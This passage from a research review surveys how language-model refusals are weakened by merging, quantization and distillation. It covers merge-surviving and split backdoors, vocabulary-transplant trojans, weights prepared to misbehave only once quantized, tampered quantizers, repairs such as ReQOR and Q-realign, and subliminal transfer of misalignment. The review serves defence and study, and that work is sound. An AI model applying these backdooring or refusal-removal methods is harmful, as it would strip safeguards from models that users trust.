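| | SLERP | 82.3 | 86.0 | 90.7 |

In five of the six cases, the automatic search on specialist questions alone produced a less safe merged model than the manual search did. The automatic search did not reward refusals, so it could select merges that refused less often. Specialist accuracy did not improve in return and was about the same or slightly lower.

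The subtitle fits the Mistral merges better than the Llama ones, which stayed much closer to Llama's level of safety than to OpenBioLLM's. The worst results came from merging Mistral with MAmmoTH and the mathematics model WizardMath. The least safe parent gave safe answers 65.0% of the time, but two of the merges did so only 49.1% and 48.3% of the time. Part of this drop may come from the two specialists' changes adding up, because both had moved away from Mistral's refusals and the λs in these methods don't have to sum to one. But a third method, LM-Cocktail, takes a true weighted average, and its merge scored 62.3%, also slightly below every parent.

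### Source models built to survive merging

Merging can dilute an attacker's changes too. In *Merge Hijacking*, Yuan, Xu and colleagues (2025) gave a Llama 3 model an ordinary backdoor that worked every time, but it stopped working entirely after they merged the model with two clean ones. Research on merging attacks has therefore concentrated on making the hidden change survive. *BadMerging* (2024) did this for image models, and *Merge Hijacking* extended it to language models.

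The attacker publishes one doctored model and knows the base model, but not which other models the victim will merge it with, by what method or in what proportions. The attack concentrates the backdoor in fewer weights and strengthens it, so that enough of it remains after merging dilutes it. The tests covered Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 7B with four merge methods.

The attack success rate was above 90% throughout. On Llama 3 it was 100% with task arithmetic and at least 91.8% with every other method. With task arithmetic, the compromised merge scored 74.4% on the task the doctored model was supposed to be good at, compared with 77.8% for a merge of clean models, and the two merges scored about the same on the other tasks. The attack still worked when the doctored model made up a fifth of the merge, but weakened at lower shares. It also worked when the researchers merged a doctored model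 with public ones, including a mathematics model from NVIDIA.

The backdoor in these tests made the model output a fixed word instead of classifying a text. The results show that a hidden behaviour can survive merging, but they don't measure whether a merged model stops refusing.

Zhang, He and colleagues (2026) did measure that in *RogueMerge*. They also ran Merge Hijacking for comparison, and its attack success rate was 0% with all four merge methods in their main test. They attribute this to their models writing longer text, where the small errors introduced by merging build up from one token to the next. They may also have tuned the attack less carefully than the team that developed it. Either way, the 90% figure applies to short classification answers and may not hold for a chat assistant.

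RogueMerge simulates many possible merges while training the doctored model, including unfavourable ones, and trains the attack to work in all of them. The researchers produced more than 170 merged models with six merge methods, mostly from Llama 3 8B. To make the refusal experiment harder, they included a model fine-tuned for safety in the merges.

A clean merge complied with simple harmful requests 2% of the time and a compromised one 77.3%, averaged over four methods. On more elaborate jailbreak prompts, which try to talk a model out of refusing, the rate rose from 27% to 68.3%. Backdoors worked at least 99% of the time. The attack also raised the rate at which merged models revealed an operator's hidden instructions from about 8% to 78%. The effect on prompt injection was smaller, with the rate rising from about 30% to 48% in the comparable test.

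A user checking benchmark scores would have had no reason to worry, because the compromised merges scored slightly higher than the clean ones. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to their training, which also rewarded good performance after merging. Adding more models to the merge weakened the attack but didn't stop it. With five task models, the merged model complied with 63.8% of harmful requests, down from 88% in the smallest merge.

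In the basic attack, the doctored model complies with harmful requests even before it is merged, so a user who ran a standard safety test on it would notice. Zhang and colleagues therefore built a version that complies with such requests only when a trigger is present. Its compliance rate without the trigger differed from a clean model's by about two points. After merging, the model complied about 66% of the time when the trigger was present.

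### Source models that turn harmful only together

Some attacks aim to evade tests of individual source models by spreading the harm over several of them, as the colluding adapters in the previous section did. In *From Purity to Peril* (USENIX Security 2025), Wang, Wang and colleagues trained sets of source models together so that a backdoor was absent from each one but appeared when they were merged. The attack success rate was no better than chance before merging and nearly 100% afterwards. They tested the attack on image classifiers, the older language model BERT, Llama 2 and Mistral.

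Li and colleagues applied this to refusals, with an attack they call TrojanMerge. Roughly, they find a change that would disable a model's refusals, split it into two parts that do little on their own, and hide one part in each of two source models. Averaging the models recombines the parts, and the merged model then complies with ordinary harmful requests without needing a trigger.

The table gives the percentage of 520 harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully, before and after the researchers tampered with the source models. The merges use task arithmetic.

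| Family | First source model | Second source model | Merge of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 3.1 → 26.3 | 8.1 → 29.0 | 1.9 → 71.9 |
| Llama 3 | 1.0 → 23.3 | 1.9 → 3.1 | 3.1 → 81.0 |
| Mistral | 25.0 → 23.1 | 21.9 → 26.2 | 24.0 → 85.4 |

The jump after merging was large in every model family and similar with TIES, DARE and a fourth method, KnOTS. But the claim that each source model passes a safety test on its own holds for only three of the six. The other three rose from single digits to between 23% and 29%, which a comparison with the original model would easily reveal. Ordinary benchmarks might also reveal the attack. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, the altered Mistral models scored 48.1% and 49.7%, compared with 64.1% for the originals.

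The attack also depends on how the victim merges the models. All of Li and colleagues' merges combined exactly two models, both doctored, so the attacker has to get two uploads into the same merge. With Mistral, changing the split from 60/40 to 90/10 reduced the harmful rate from 84.8% to 46.9%. Where a merge setting was left open, the researchers searched for the value that gave the highest harmful rate, so a user with ordinary settings would probably see a lower one. Anyone who tried a few harmful prompts on the merged model would discover the problem. TrojanMerge is a good argument for testing the merged model as well as its parts, but a backdoored merge could pass both tests.

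### When the harm is in the vocabulary

Models from different families usually have different vocabularies, or sets of tokens. Before combining such models, a developer may perform a tokenizer transplant, which copies tokens from one model, the donor, into another. Besides each token's text, the receiving model needs an embedding, the list of numbers that represents the token inside the network.

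Common transplant tools work out the receiving model's version of a new token from the tokens both models share. They describe the new token as a mixture of shared tokens in the donor, such as 60% of one and 40% of another, then apply the same mixture to the receiving model's versions of those tokens. The method assumes that a mixture means roughly the same thing in both models.

*The Trojan in the Vocabulary* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), by a different team from the adapter studies, shows how to exploit this assumption. The attacker adds one token to a donor model and designs its embedding so that the mixture has almost no influence in the donor but a very strong influence in the receiving model. The attacker changes only the donor's vocabulary and embeddings. The transplant tool works as intended, and the harm appears only when the victim combines the vocabularies.

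The researchers tried all 20 pairings of five models from the Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, each with at most about three billion parameters. In almost every pairing, the planted token appeared often in the receiving model's answers but hardly ever in the donor's. When Qwen2 0.5B received tokens from Ministral 3B, for example, the planted token appeared in every answer to a set of mathematics questions. The donor's benchmark scores barely changed.

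One pass of additional training on clean examples brought the rate down to nearly zero. Liu and colleagues argue that this only suppressed the token, since it came back when they artificially strengthened its embedding. That shows the planted direction was still there, but a normal user wouldn't strengthen the embedding.

The attacker can choose what text the token displays, so it could be a slur or a signal that cuts the answer short. The experiment demonstrated sabotage more than a loss of safeguards, because it didn't test whether the model refused harmful requests. A token that keeps appearing in answers is also easy to notice. The attacker must know in advance which model will receive the transplant and how the tool works, so the attack suits a popular pairing of models better than merges in general.

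### Merging as a defence

Hammoud and colleagues also treated refusing as a skill to preserve. They had an uncensored model write harmful questions, collected refusals from the safer parents, and added these examples to the automatic search for the best proportions. The last column of their table shows that this improved safety in every case compared with searching on specialist questions alone, with little effect on specialist accuracy. Using 200 refusal examples worked nearly as well as using 1,000.

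This defence can only recover refusals that at least one parent still has, and it may not recover all of them. The best Mistral merge reached 78.3%, well short of Mistral's own 91.5%. But the defence takes little effort, and a user already running an automatic search has no good reason to leave it out.

Li and colleagues tried it against TrojanMerge and report that it failed because the search gave nearly all the weight to one of the two doctored models. It mainly failed to combine the models. The user would end up with something close to a single source model, which would lack the other model's skills but was far less harmful than the merge.

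Users can also merge an aligned model back in after fine-tuning has weakened the refusals. In the toy example, this means adding more of the parent that scores +2. Thakkar, Fournier and colleagues did this in *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* by interpolating between the changes that made a model a specialist and those that made it safe. They report safer specialists that remained useful. The survey *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) describes SafeMERGE, a more selective method that merges only some of the layers.

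The model mixed back in has to be aligned. "Base model" often means the raw model before any safety training, and merging towards that weakens the safeguards. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged the chat versions of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B towards their raw versions in steps. Scores on a test of toxic writing got worse, then levelled off near those of the raw models. Scores on a test of hazardous knowledge barely changed, which fits the view that safety training mostly affects what a model will say.

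The paper argues that such merges add no new risk, since the raw model is already public and any merge must be at least as safe. The first point is reasonable if the concern is what a determined attacker can obtain, but it doesn't help a user who believes the merged model still has the chat version's refusals. The second point assumes that a merged model is never less safe than both of its parents, which Hammoud and colleagues' results contradict.

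Averaging can also remove backdoors, for the same reason that ordinary backdoors don't survive a merge. The survey cites 2024 work by Arora and colleagues, who cleaned backdoored models this way without knowing anything about the attack. *Backdoor Vectors* (2025) treats a backdoor as a task vector and proposes subtracting one from the merged model. It reports that this works even against an unknown backdoor. The paper also describes a stronger merging attack.

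These defenses seem less reliable against attacks designed with merging in mind. Liu and colleagues merged two of their sabotaged models with clean official versions, using three methods, and the planted token still appeared in at least 99.6% of answers. Zhang and colleagues tried limiting the size of each task vector. The strictest limit cut compliance with harmful requests from 69.8% to 29.5%, but also lowered the merged model's average performance from 128% of the base model's to 114%. Fine-tuning the doctored model on clean data before merging lowered compliance only to 58.3%.

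### Tampered recipes and tampered source models

Someone can compromise a merge by tampering with a source model or with the recipe. In the first case, the victim follows an unaltered recipe, but one of the files it lists contains a hidden change. In the second, the source models are what their makers claim, but someone has altered the proportions in the recipe or substituted a different model.

The evidence on weakened safeguards concerns source models rather than merge recipes. The attackers in Merge Hijacking, TrojanMerge and RogueMerge supply doctored weights and leave the recipe to the victim, and the attacker in the vocabulary study supplies a doctored donor model. *Merger-as-a-Stealer* (Lu, Zuo and colleagues, 2025) comes closest to describing a hostile recipe, because the attacker performs the merge. But that attacker wants to extract personal information from an aligned model, not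 to distribute a weakened one.

A hostile recipe is still plausible. Hammoud and colleagues' results show that the choice of proportions alone can change a merge's safety score by more than ten points, and MergeKit's web version offers ready-made recipes to people who may not examine them. A recipe is short enough to read, so an unfamiliar source model would stand out, but a change in proportions would be harder to spot because there is no standard value to compare it with. The recipe on a model card may also differ from the one the uploader used, and a user can check this only by rebuilding the merge.

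All of these attacks were laboratory experiments. Yuan and colleagues came closest to real conditions by merging with public models, but they made the doctored model themselves. None of the studies reports a hostile merge found on a hub, and they don't establish whether any exist. Merging can also weaken safeguards by accident. MAmmoTH, WizardMath and OpenBioLLM were ordinary public models that people had reason to merge for their skills, and anyone who did so without testing the result could have published a model with weaker refusals than its model card suggested.

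## Quantized copies and calibration sets

Quantization usually comes last, after any fine-tuning or merging. A program called a quantizer rounds each weight to one of a fixed set of values. If those values are 0.5 apart, a weight of 0.24 becomes 0 and a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.5, so two nearly equal weights end up 0.5 apart. Rounding can also make quite different weights equal, as when 0.26 and 0.74 both become 0.5.

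One common 4-bit format rounds the weights in each group of 64 to that group's own grid of sixteen values. Rounding can make models behave differently even if they behaved alike at full precision, and it can also turn models that behaved differently into identical copies. A safety test of the full-precision model therefore doesn't show that the quantized copy is safe.

### What the calibration set does

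The simplest method, round-to-nearest, moves each weight to the closest grid point and needs no sample texts. More careful methods try to preserve what each layer of the network outputs. If W stands for a layer's original weights, Q for the quantized ones and X for the inputs that reach the layer when the sample texts run through the model, the quantizer looks for the Q that minimises

‖WX − QX‖²

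The calibration set affects rounding through X. Suppose a layer multiplies each of its two inputs by a weight of 0.2 and adds the results. Round-to-nearest on the 0.5 grid turns both weights into 0. When both inputs are 1, the original layer outputs 0.4 and the rounded one outputs 0. Rounding the first weight up to 0.5 instead gives 0.5, which is much closer. But when the first input is 1 and the second is 0, the original layer outputs 0.2, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5. If every calibration text activates both inputs, the quantizer will round one weight up, and a text that activates only that weight's input will have a larger error than under round-to-nearest.

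Calibration sets often consist of encyclopedia articles or general web text, which contain few harmful requests, so the quantizer is optimized very little for accuracy on the inputs a model needs to refuse. The formula also measures only how closely Q matches W, not whether W's answers are right. Adding harmful requests to the calibration set of a model that refuses them should therefore, in principle, help preserve the refusals.

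*Anosognosia in LLMs* (2026) notes that GPTQ and AWQ, two popular methods, use a calibration set, while round-to-nearest doesn't. LLM.int8(), NF4 and FP4, which users can apply while loading a model, don't use one either. For GGUF files, *Mind the Gap* (Egashira, Staab and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes i-quants, which use calibration texts, from the more widely used k-quants, which set the grid from the weights alone. However, someone making a k-quant can still supply an importance matrix, a record of how strongly sample texts activate different parts of the model. The format name of a GGUF file therefore doesn't show whether the file's maker used a calibration set.

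### Refusals lost to ordinary compression

People commonly judge a quantized model by its perplexity, which measures how badly it predicts ordinary text. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025) argue in *Alignment-Aware Quantization for LLM Safety* that this can mislead. They compressed four chat models to 4 bits, including the intermediate values that a model computes as it runs, which is harsher than compressing the weights alone. When they compressed Llama 3.1 8B by minimising the usual squared error, its perplexity rose only from 7.23 to 8.37, but its score on SafetyBench, a test of safety knowledge and judgement, fell from 62.6 to 57.2. The model had scored 50.3 before any safety training, so compression erased more than two-fifths of the gain.

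This is weaker evidence about refusals than it appears, because SafetyBench consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model can answer them well and still comply with a harmful request. The compressed model also lost six points on the MMLU general knowledge test, so it had become somewhat worse overall. Better evidence comes from the method that Wee and colleagues propose, which pushes the compressed model towards the safety-trained version and away from the raw one. The resulting copy reached 60.1 on SafetyBench with a perplexity of 8.41, so two copies with almost the same perplexity differed by about three points on safety.

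*Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) measured refusals directly in 51 combinations of model and format. In ten of them, the refusal rate fell by 11 to 68 percentage points while a score for the quality of ordinary answers held roughly steady or improved. Seven of the ten were among the eleven AWQ and GPTQ copies tested. The table shows how these seven changed, in percentage points.

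| Model | Method | Quality score | Refusals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
| | GPTQ | 0.0 | −20.9 |
| Mistral 7B | AWQ | −1.5 | −15.9 |
| | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |

The largest losses were in very small models, and the audit included no models above the 7B class. The other three cases were GGUF files at 2 or 3 bits. Q4_K_M, a 4-bit k-quant, changed the refusal rate by less than three points in all six models, although one of the six still failed the audit after other checks.

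Other studies found smaller effects, with quantization sometimes reducing safety and sometimes improving it. In *Preserving Fairness and Safety in Quantized LLMs Through Critical Weight Protection* (2026), the share of safe answers from Llama 3.1 8B fell from 83.3% to 80.6% with AWQ and 78.7% with GPTQ, while Gemma 7B became very slightly safer with both. *Jagged Robustness* (2026) reports a case in which a 4-bit integer format raised the share of unsafe requests the model fulfilled from 14.7% to 19%, while AWQ lowered it to 11%. The integer format also raised the rate of deceptive answers by 11 percentage points.

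*Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (Kaya, 2026) examines why these results disagree. It compares 4-bit copies of three small models with their originals. When the test supplied the opening words of a compliant reply, the quantized Qwen2.5 3B continued into harmful content 24.2% of the time, compared with 18.0% for the original. Llama 3.2 3B shifted the other way on a different test. Given 400 jailbreak prompts, the original complied with 45.0% and the quantized copy with 34.8%. The quantized copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so it wasn't better at recognising harm.

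Kaya then changed the weights by the same amount as quantization does, but in random patterns. On average, these changes had almost no effect, whereas reversing the real rounding errors reversed the shift in behaviour. The outcome seems to depend on the direction in which each weight is rounded rather than on how much precision the model loses. Q4_K_M again left refusals about where they were, which is reassuring for laptop users, although this result also comes from small models.

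Checking a quantized copy requires comparing its answers with the original's on more than a handful of prompts. Kaya's automated judge gave even 8-bit copies a different verdict from the original on 3% to 10% of prompts, although their overall rate of harmful answers barely changed. Inspecting the refusal direction doesn't replace this comparison, because Kadadekar found the direction almost unchanged in every AWQ and GPTQ copy, including those that had stopped refusing.

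### How much the choice of texts matters

Calibration texts help determine the pattern of rounding, so they should matter if that pattern decides whether refusals survive. They can affect a model's abilities. In *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (2026), a 3-bit GPTQ copy of Qwen3 4B averaged 28% on a set of reasoning tests when calibrated on Wikipedia text and 65% when calibrated on worked solutions to mathematics problems. *Outliers and Calibration Sets have Diminishing Effect on Quantization of Modern LLMs* (2024) even calibrated models on random punctuation, and concluded that the choice of calibration texts matters less for newer models. It tested 4-bit copies, and the coarser grid at 3 bits may explain much of the difference between the two papers' results.

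In *Q-resafe*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025; not the team that poisoned copies of public adapters) quantized Llama 2 7B with very small sets of "assisting" texts. One set was harmless, one contained harmless-looking instructions with answers that encouraged compliance, and one contained openly harmful instructions and answers. The model complied with 0.3% of harmful requests before quantization, and the table gives the percentages for the 4-bit copies.

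| Method | Harmless texts | Indirectly harmful texts | Openly harmful texts |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQLM | 18.5 | 75.5 | 77.4 |
| LLM-QAT | 16.9 | 82.9 | 71.2 |
| QLoRA | 42.3 | 83.4 | 85.3 |

All three methods, as used here, fine-tune the model on the texts, so both the harmful answers and the compression change the model. The experiment therefore mostly confirms that fine-tuning on harmful examples removes refusals, and its results are not about calibration in the sense of the formula above. The paper also reports 42.4% for AWQ, which it treats as using no assisting texts, but that figure comes from a test with more random sampling, in which the unquantized model already complied 29.8% of the time.

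None of these studies measured how refusals change when only the calibration texts for GPTQ or AWQ vary. Wee and colleagues, who calibrated on 128 samples from Wikipedia, leave the effect of different calibration sets to future work. The experiment would take little compute, and it would show whether a careless choice of texts actually causes models to lose refusals, which is so far only plausible.

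### A quantizer that can't be trusted

Rounding a weight up instead of down changes it by no more than one grid step, but quantizing a model involves millions or billions of such choices. *Rounding-Guided Backdoor Injection in Deep Learning Model Quantization* (Chen, Zhang et al., 2025) shows that someone who controls these choices can use them to install a backdoor. In the paper's attack, QuRA, the victim supplies a clean model and clean calibration texts or images to a quantization tool or online service. Tampered code in the tool uses the calibration data to choose roundings that build up a response to a trigger while keeping ordinary accuracy high. In an image classifier, the backdoor worked every time and accuracy fell by 0.8%. A preliminary experiment suggested that 8-bit grids leave much less room for this attack than 4-bit ones.

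QuRA's tests covered only small models. *LLMQuA* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), by largely the same team, adapted the idea to large language models. On examples the models had classified correctly, the attack cut the accuracy of content moderation by up to 67.91%. In another test, the models refused more than 90% of the harmless queries the attacker targeted. Average performance on other tasks hardly changed, and many of the defences the team tried either missed the attack or took substantial resources to run. The moderation result matters most for safeguards, since an organisation could be relying on the compressed model to filter what another model receives or writes.

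The attack requires control of the quantization software. Someone who publishes ready-made quantized files doesn't need the attack, because they can retrain the weights before compressing them. It is more of a threat to a careful organisation that gets the original weights from the developer and compresses them with someone else's tool.

Neither QuRA nor LLMQuA shows that attackers could succeed by adding bad texts to the calibration set of a quantizer they haven't tampered with. That would be much easier to attempt, since many people reuse other people's calibration files. But such a quantizer is designed to reproduce the original model's behaviour on whatever calibration texts it is given, so attackers could only hope to make the quantized copy less faithful on other texts. Nobody seems to have shown how much that could weaken refusals.

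### Weights prepared to misbehave after quantization

A publisher can also exploit rounding without changing the quantizer. Many full-precision models round to the same quantized copy, so a publisher who wants that copy to misbehave can search among those models for one that behaves well. The uploaded model can pass tests at full precision, and the harmful behaviour appears when someone else quantizes it. The attack needs no trigger phrase because quantization activates the behaviour.

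Researchers had already made image classifiers that misbehaved only after quantization when Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2024) did the same with language models in *Exploiting LLM Quantization*. Once quantized, their models wrote insecure code, inserted chosen content into answers or refused harmless requests. The attack worked on simple formats such as LLM.int8() and NF4, where the publisher can calculate exactly how far each weight can move without changing its rounded value.

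*Mind the Gap*, by much of the same team, extends the attack to GGUF k-quants, whose grids are harder to predict. Across three models and nine formats, it reports gaps between quantized and full-precision behaviour of 88.7 percentage points for insecure code, 85.0 for inserted content and 30.1 for unnecessary refusals. In this scenario, an honest volunteer converts the model to GGUF and shares the result. A user who checked the volunteer's reputation would find nothing wrong, because the upstream publisher is responsible for the attack.

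*Durable Quantization Conditioned Misalignment Attack on Large Language Models* (Dong, Li and Guo, 2025) applies the method to refusals with an attack called Q-Misalign. The attacked model refuses harmful requests at full precision but complies after quantization, and the attack is designed to survive later fine-tuning by the user. *Adversarial Contrastive Learning for LLM Quantization Attacks* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reports success rates of up to 97.69% for compliance with harmful requests, 92.40% for inserted advertisements and 86.00% for unnecessary refusals.

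These attacks did not cover quantization methods that use calibration texts. *Widening the Gap* (Zhan, Egashira and colleagues, 2026) introduced an attack that works on three such methods, AWQ, GPTQ and GGUF i-quants. It exploits the fact that one unusually large weight can stretch the grid for its whole group, so that the ordinary weights around it round to zero. There is little reason to expect a better calibration set to help. *Quantization Backdoors to Deep Learning Commercial Frameworks* found in 2021 that a backdoor of this type in an image classifier worked nearly 100% of the time whichever calibration data the user chose. *Hijacking a Trusted LLM in Real-World Quantized Deployments* (2026) shows that adapters can carry a similar attack and stay mostly dormant at full precision.

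Seo, Park and Park (2026) reran several of these attacks in *ReQOR* to test a repair. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that two of their four models fulfilled, averaged over three simple quantization formats. The last two columns show results with the small and full versions of the repair.

| Model | Attack | Full precision | Quantized | Small repair | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
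| Llama 3.2 3B | Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | 0.0 | 86.2 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Dong and colleagues | 0.7 | 85.1 | 2.4 | 1.1 |
| | Song and colleagues | 5.1 | 91.1 | 3.3 | 1.1 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | Egashira and colleagues, 2024 | 0.0 | 82.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| | Dong and colleagues | 3.8 | 82.9 | 5.3 | 3.8 |
| | Song and colleagues | 14.9 | 88.2 | 2.4 | 0.0 |

The attack from Song and colleagues was the strongest after quantization, but its effects were less well hidden beforehand. The Qwen model prepared with it fulfilled 14.9% of harmful requests at full precision, and Seo and colleagues excluded one Gemma result because the supposedly harmless version fulfilled two-thirds of such requests.

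*Quantization-Triggered Backdoors in Language Models* (2026) points out that an outsider who publishes on a hub can't know which quantizer its users will choose, though an insider at a supplier may. Not knowing the quantizer is only a modest obstacle, because most users pick from a few common formats, and both *Mind the Gap* and Song and colleagues describe attacks that cover several formats at once. The attack depends more on people testing the full-precision model and then running a compressed one. Even the most basic safety test, if run on the compressed file, would expose a model that fulfils over 80% of harmful requests.

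The evidence for prepared weights is much stronger than for poisoned calibration sets. Several papers have demonstrated the prepared-weights attack on different models and formats, and Seo and colleagues reproduced it in their own tests. Two closely related studies cover harmful quantizers, and no study in this literature directly demonstrates an attack using poisoned texts alone. All of this evidence is experimental, and none of the studies reports finding a prepared model, a tampered quantizer or a poisoned calibration set in use.

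### Repairs

The quantization step can restore refusals that earlier fine-tuning weakened. Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) observe in *Q-realign* that fine-tuning makes a model's internal activity on harmful requests harder to distinguish from its activity on harmless ones. Their method chooses quantization settings that separate the two again while reproducing the fine-tuned model's activity on harmless requests.

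The tests of Q-realign used versions of Llama 2 7B fine-tuned on data containing 0% to 20% harmful examples. The average rate of harmful answers was 37.34% with no defence, 12.73% with the best rival defence and 7.64% with Q-realign. Average accuracy fell from 47.88% to 47.19%. Processing a 7B model took under 40 minutes on one consumer graphics card. The method needs a collection of harmful instructions and the original safety-trained model. The main results are for 8-bit copies, which lose far less to rounding than the 4-bit copies common on laptops.

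ReQOR defends against prepared weights. Using 50 harmless prompts, it feeds the same inputs to the full-precision and quantized versions of each layer and records how their outputs differ. It then adds a small adapter that restores the full-precision result along the directions where the outputs differ most. The defender doesn't have to know whether anyone has tampered with the model, or what the hidden behaviour is.

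Adding random noise to the weights before quantization is a simpler defence, presumably because it moves some of the weights the attacker set out of their intended grid intervals. At the right strength, it worked about as well as ReQOR against the three attacks in the table. At a tenth of that strength, up to 47.56% of harmful requests still succeeded on one model, and at ten times that strength, the noise badly damaged the model's abilities. A defender who doesn't know the attack has no obvious way to choose the right strength.

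Noise also did little against the outlier attack from Zhan and colleagues. In the eight configurations where that attack worked, it succeeded 68.17% of the time without a defence and 58.67% with noise. The small version of ReQOR cut the success rate to 6.92% and the full version to 0.33%. In the main experiments, the small version raised average memory use from 2.81 to 2.90 gigabytes. The full version raised it to 4.90 gigabytes, which loses much of the memory saved by quantization.

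Seo and colleagues didn't test the repair against an attacker who knows about it and prepares weights whose rounding errors barely show on harmless text. ReQOR also needs the full-precision weights, so a user who has only a GGUF file would have to download the much larger original before building the repair.

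## Distillation data

Distillation trains a model on what another model wrote or predicted, without copying its weights as merging and quantization do. Developers usually use it to give a smaller student much of a large teacher's ability. *Selective Transfer through Sequence Distillation* (Mansurov, Bolatzhanova and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of DeepSeek, which used reasoning from its R1 model to train smaller Qwen and Llama models.

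Several experiments since 2025 have shown that a student model can pick up its teacher's faults without receiving any of its weights, even after every bad answer has been removed from the data.

### Text, probabilities and shared datasets

The simplest form of distillation is fine-tuning on text that the teacher wrote. Another form uses the teacher's output probabilities. Suppose the next word in a sentence could be "dog", "cat" or "rabbit", and the teacher gives them probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%. A student trained on text sees one word, most often "dog". A student trained on probabilities sees all three numbers, and at each position in the text its training reduces

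Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x))

where p(x) and q(x) are the probabilities that the teacher and the student give to token x, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The sum is zero when the two models agree. If a fault in the teacher raises "cat" from 30% to 31%, one example is enough to expose the change to the second student. It would take thousands of sampled words to show the first student the same thing.

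*Pay Attention to the Triggers* (De Muri, Vero and colleagues, 2025) describes distillation on probabilities as especially popular for language models. This method requires access to the teacher's probabilities and, in the simplest case, a student with the same vocabulary. Distillation on text requires neither, so a file of one model's answers can train almost any other model, and people share such files on hubs.

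One group collects the prompts for a distillation dataset, another has a teacher model answer them, and others filter the answers or combine them with more data before anyone trains a student model. Much of the material comes from crowdsourcing and open-source communities, and *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* notes that it is hard to vet. *PoisonForge* (2026) calls the result an "unverified data supply chain". Alpaca, one of the most reused collections, has 52,000 examples, and reading them all at ten seconds each would take about 144 hours.

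### Subliminal learning

Reading every example in a distillation dataset might not show what a student model will learn from it. *Subliminal Learning* (Cloud, Le and colleagues, 2025) found that a student can acquire a teacher's trait from data that has no apparent connection with that trait. *Nature* published the study in April 2026.

In the main experiment, the researchers told a model to love owls and had it continue sequences of numbers. They discarded every answer that broke a strict format, which left only numbers and punctuation. They then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the original model on the remaining answers. After fine-tuning, the copy named owls as its favourite animal substantially more often. The researchers found the same effect with other animals and with trees.

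Nature Asia's *人工知能:LLMの特性はデータに含まれる隠れたシグナルをつうじてほかのモデルに漏れ出すかもしれない* (2026), a press summary of the *Nature* paper, reports that a GPT-4.1 student trained on numbers from a teacher with a favourite animal or tree named that favourite over 60% of the time. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no favourite, named it 12% of the time, so training on numbers doesn't produce the preference by itself.

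Misalignment passed from teacher to student in the same way. The researchers removed numbers with negative associations, such as 666, from a misaligned teacher's output, but a student trained on the rest still gave harmful answers. In another test, a teacher made misaligned by training on insecure code wrote out its reasoning on mathematics problems, and the researchers kept only correct solutions whose reasoning looked aligned. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not. This test is closer to normal practice, because developers often train on other models' reasoning and keep the examples with correct answers.

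Cloud and colleagues checked whether their filters had missed something. They asked language models to find the trait in the data, with and without examples, and read many samples themselves. None of these methods reliably revealed the trait.

Changing the student model gives the best evidence that the signal isn't ordinary meaning. Numbers from a teacher based on GPT-4.1 nano affected a student based on the same model but not one based on Qwen2.5. If the meaning of the numbers had conveyed a love of owls, any capable model should have been able to learn it. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, probably because OpenAI trained both from the same checkpoint.

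The teacher and student must share a base model, which rules out many ordinary cases, such as a large teacher and a small student that OpenAI or Alibaba trained separately. But this condition is easy to meet on a model hub, where thousands of fine-tunes are built on the same few releases. Someone who trains a copy of Qwen2.5 7B on answers from another person's Qwen2.5 7B fine-tune meets it, possibly without knowing.

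### Why a shared starting point matters

Cloud and colleagues also proved a theorem about this. Let θ₀ be the weights that the teacher and student start from, and θ₀ + d the teacher's weights after it has acquired the trait. The Jacobian, J, is a matrix that records how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. If d is small, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about Jd. A student that takes one small training step to reduce the squared difference changes its weights by

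s = ηJᵀJd

where η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Multiplying this step by the teacher's own change gives

d · s = η dᵀJᵀJd = η‖Jd‖²

A squared length is never negative, so the step can't move the student away from the teacher. This holds for any inputs, including number sequences. The product is zero only if the teacher's change doesn't affect the outputs used to train the student.

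Suppose a model has two weights and its only output is their sum, so that J = (1, 1). If the teacher's weights change by d = (3, −1), its output rises by 2. The student is trained only to match this rise, which moves both its weights up, in the direction (2, 2). The dot product of the two changes is 3 × 2 − 1 × 2 = 4, which is positive, but the student's second weight has moved up while the teacher's moved down. A trait that depended mostly on that weight would not transfer. The theorem therefore guarantees that the student moves towards the teacher overall, but not that any particular trait transfers.

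The argument fails at its first line if the student starts from different weights, because most of the gap between its outputs and the teacher's is then unrelated to d, and its Jacobian also differs from the teacher's.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026) reaches a similar one-step result in a different way. Real training takes thousands of steps, but the theorem covers only the first, as Zhang and Chen (2026) stress in *Quantum Subliminal Learning*. J changes as the student trains, so later steps could move it in a different direction.

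Kitkana and Arora (2026), in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, tracked every training step of a small network that reads handwritten digits. They gave it three extra outputs with no meaning, trained a teacher on digits, and trained the student only to match the teacher's extra outputs on images of random noise. The student then recognised 55.3% of real digits, where guessing would give about 10%. Training pushed it towards better digit recognition on 78% of steps, but only very slightly each time. When the researchers removed this push, accuracy fell to 10.1%, although the student matched the extra outputs as well as before.

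Zhang and Chen found much less transfer when the student learned only from the teacher's outputs on an ordinary task. They trained teachers to confuse two kinds of clothing, then trained students to copy only the teachers' answers about digits. A narrow conventional network passed on about 41% of the confusion, while a convolutional network, the usual type for images, passed on almost none.

### A single direction, and how fragile it is

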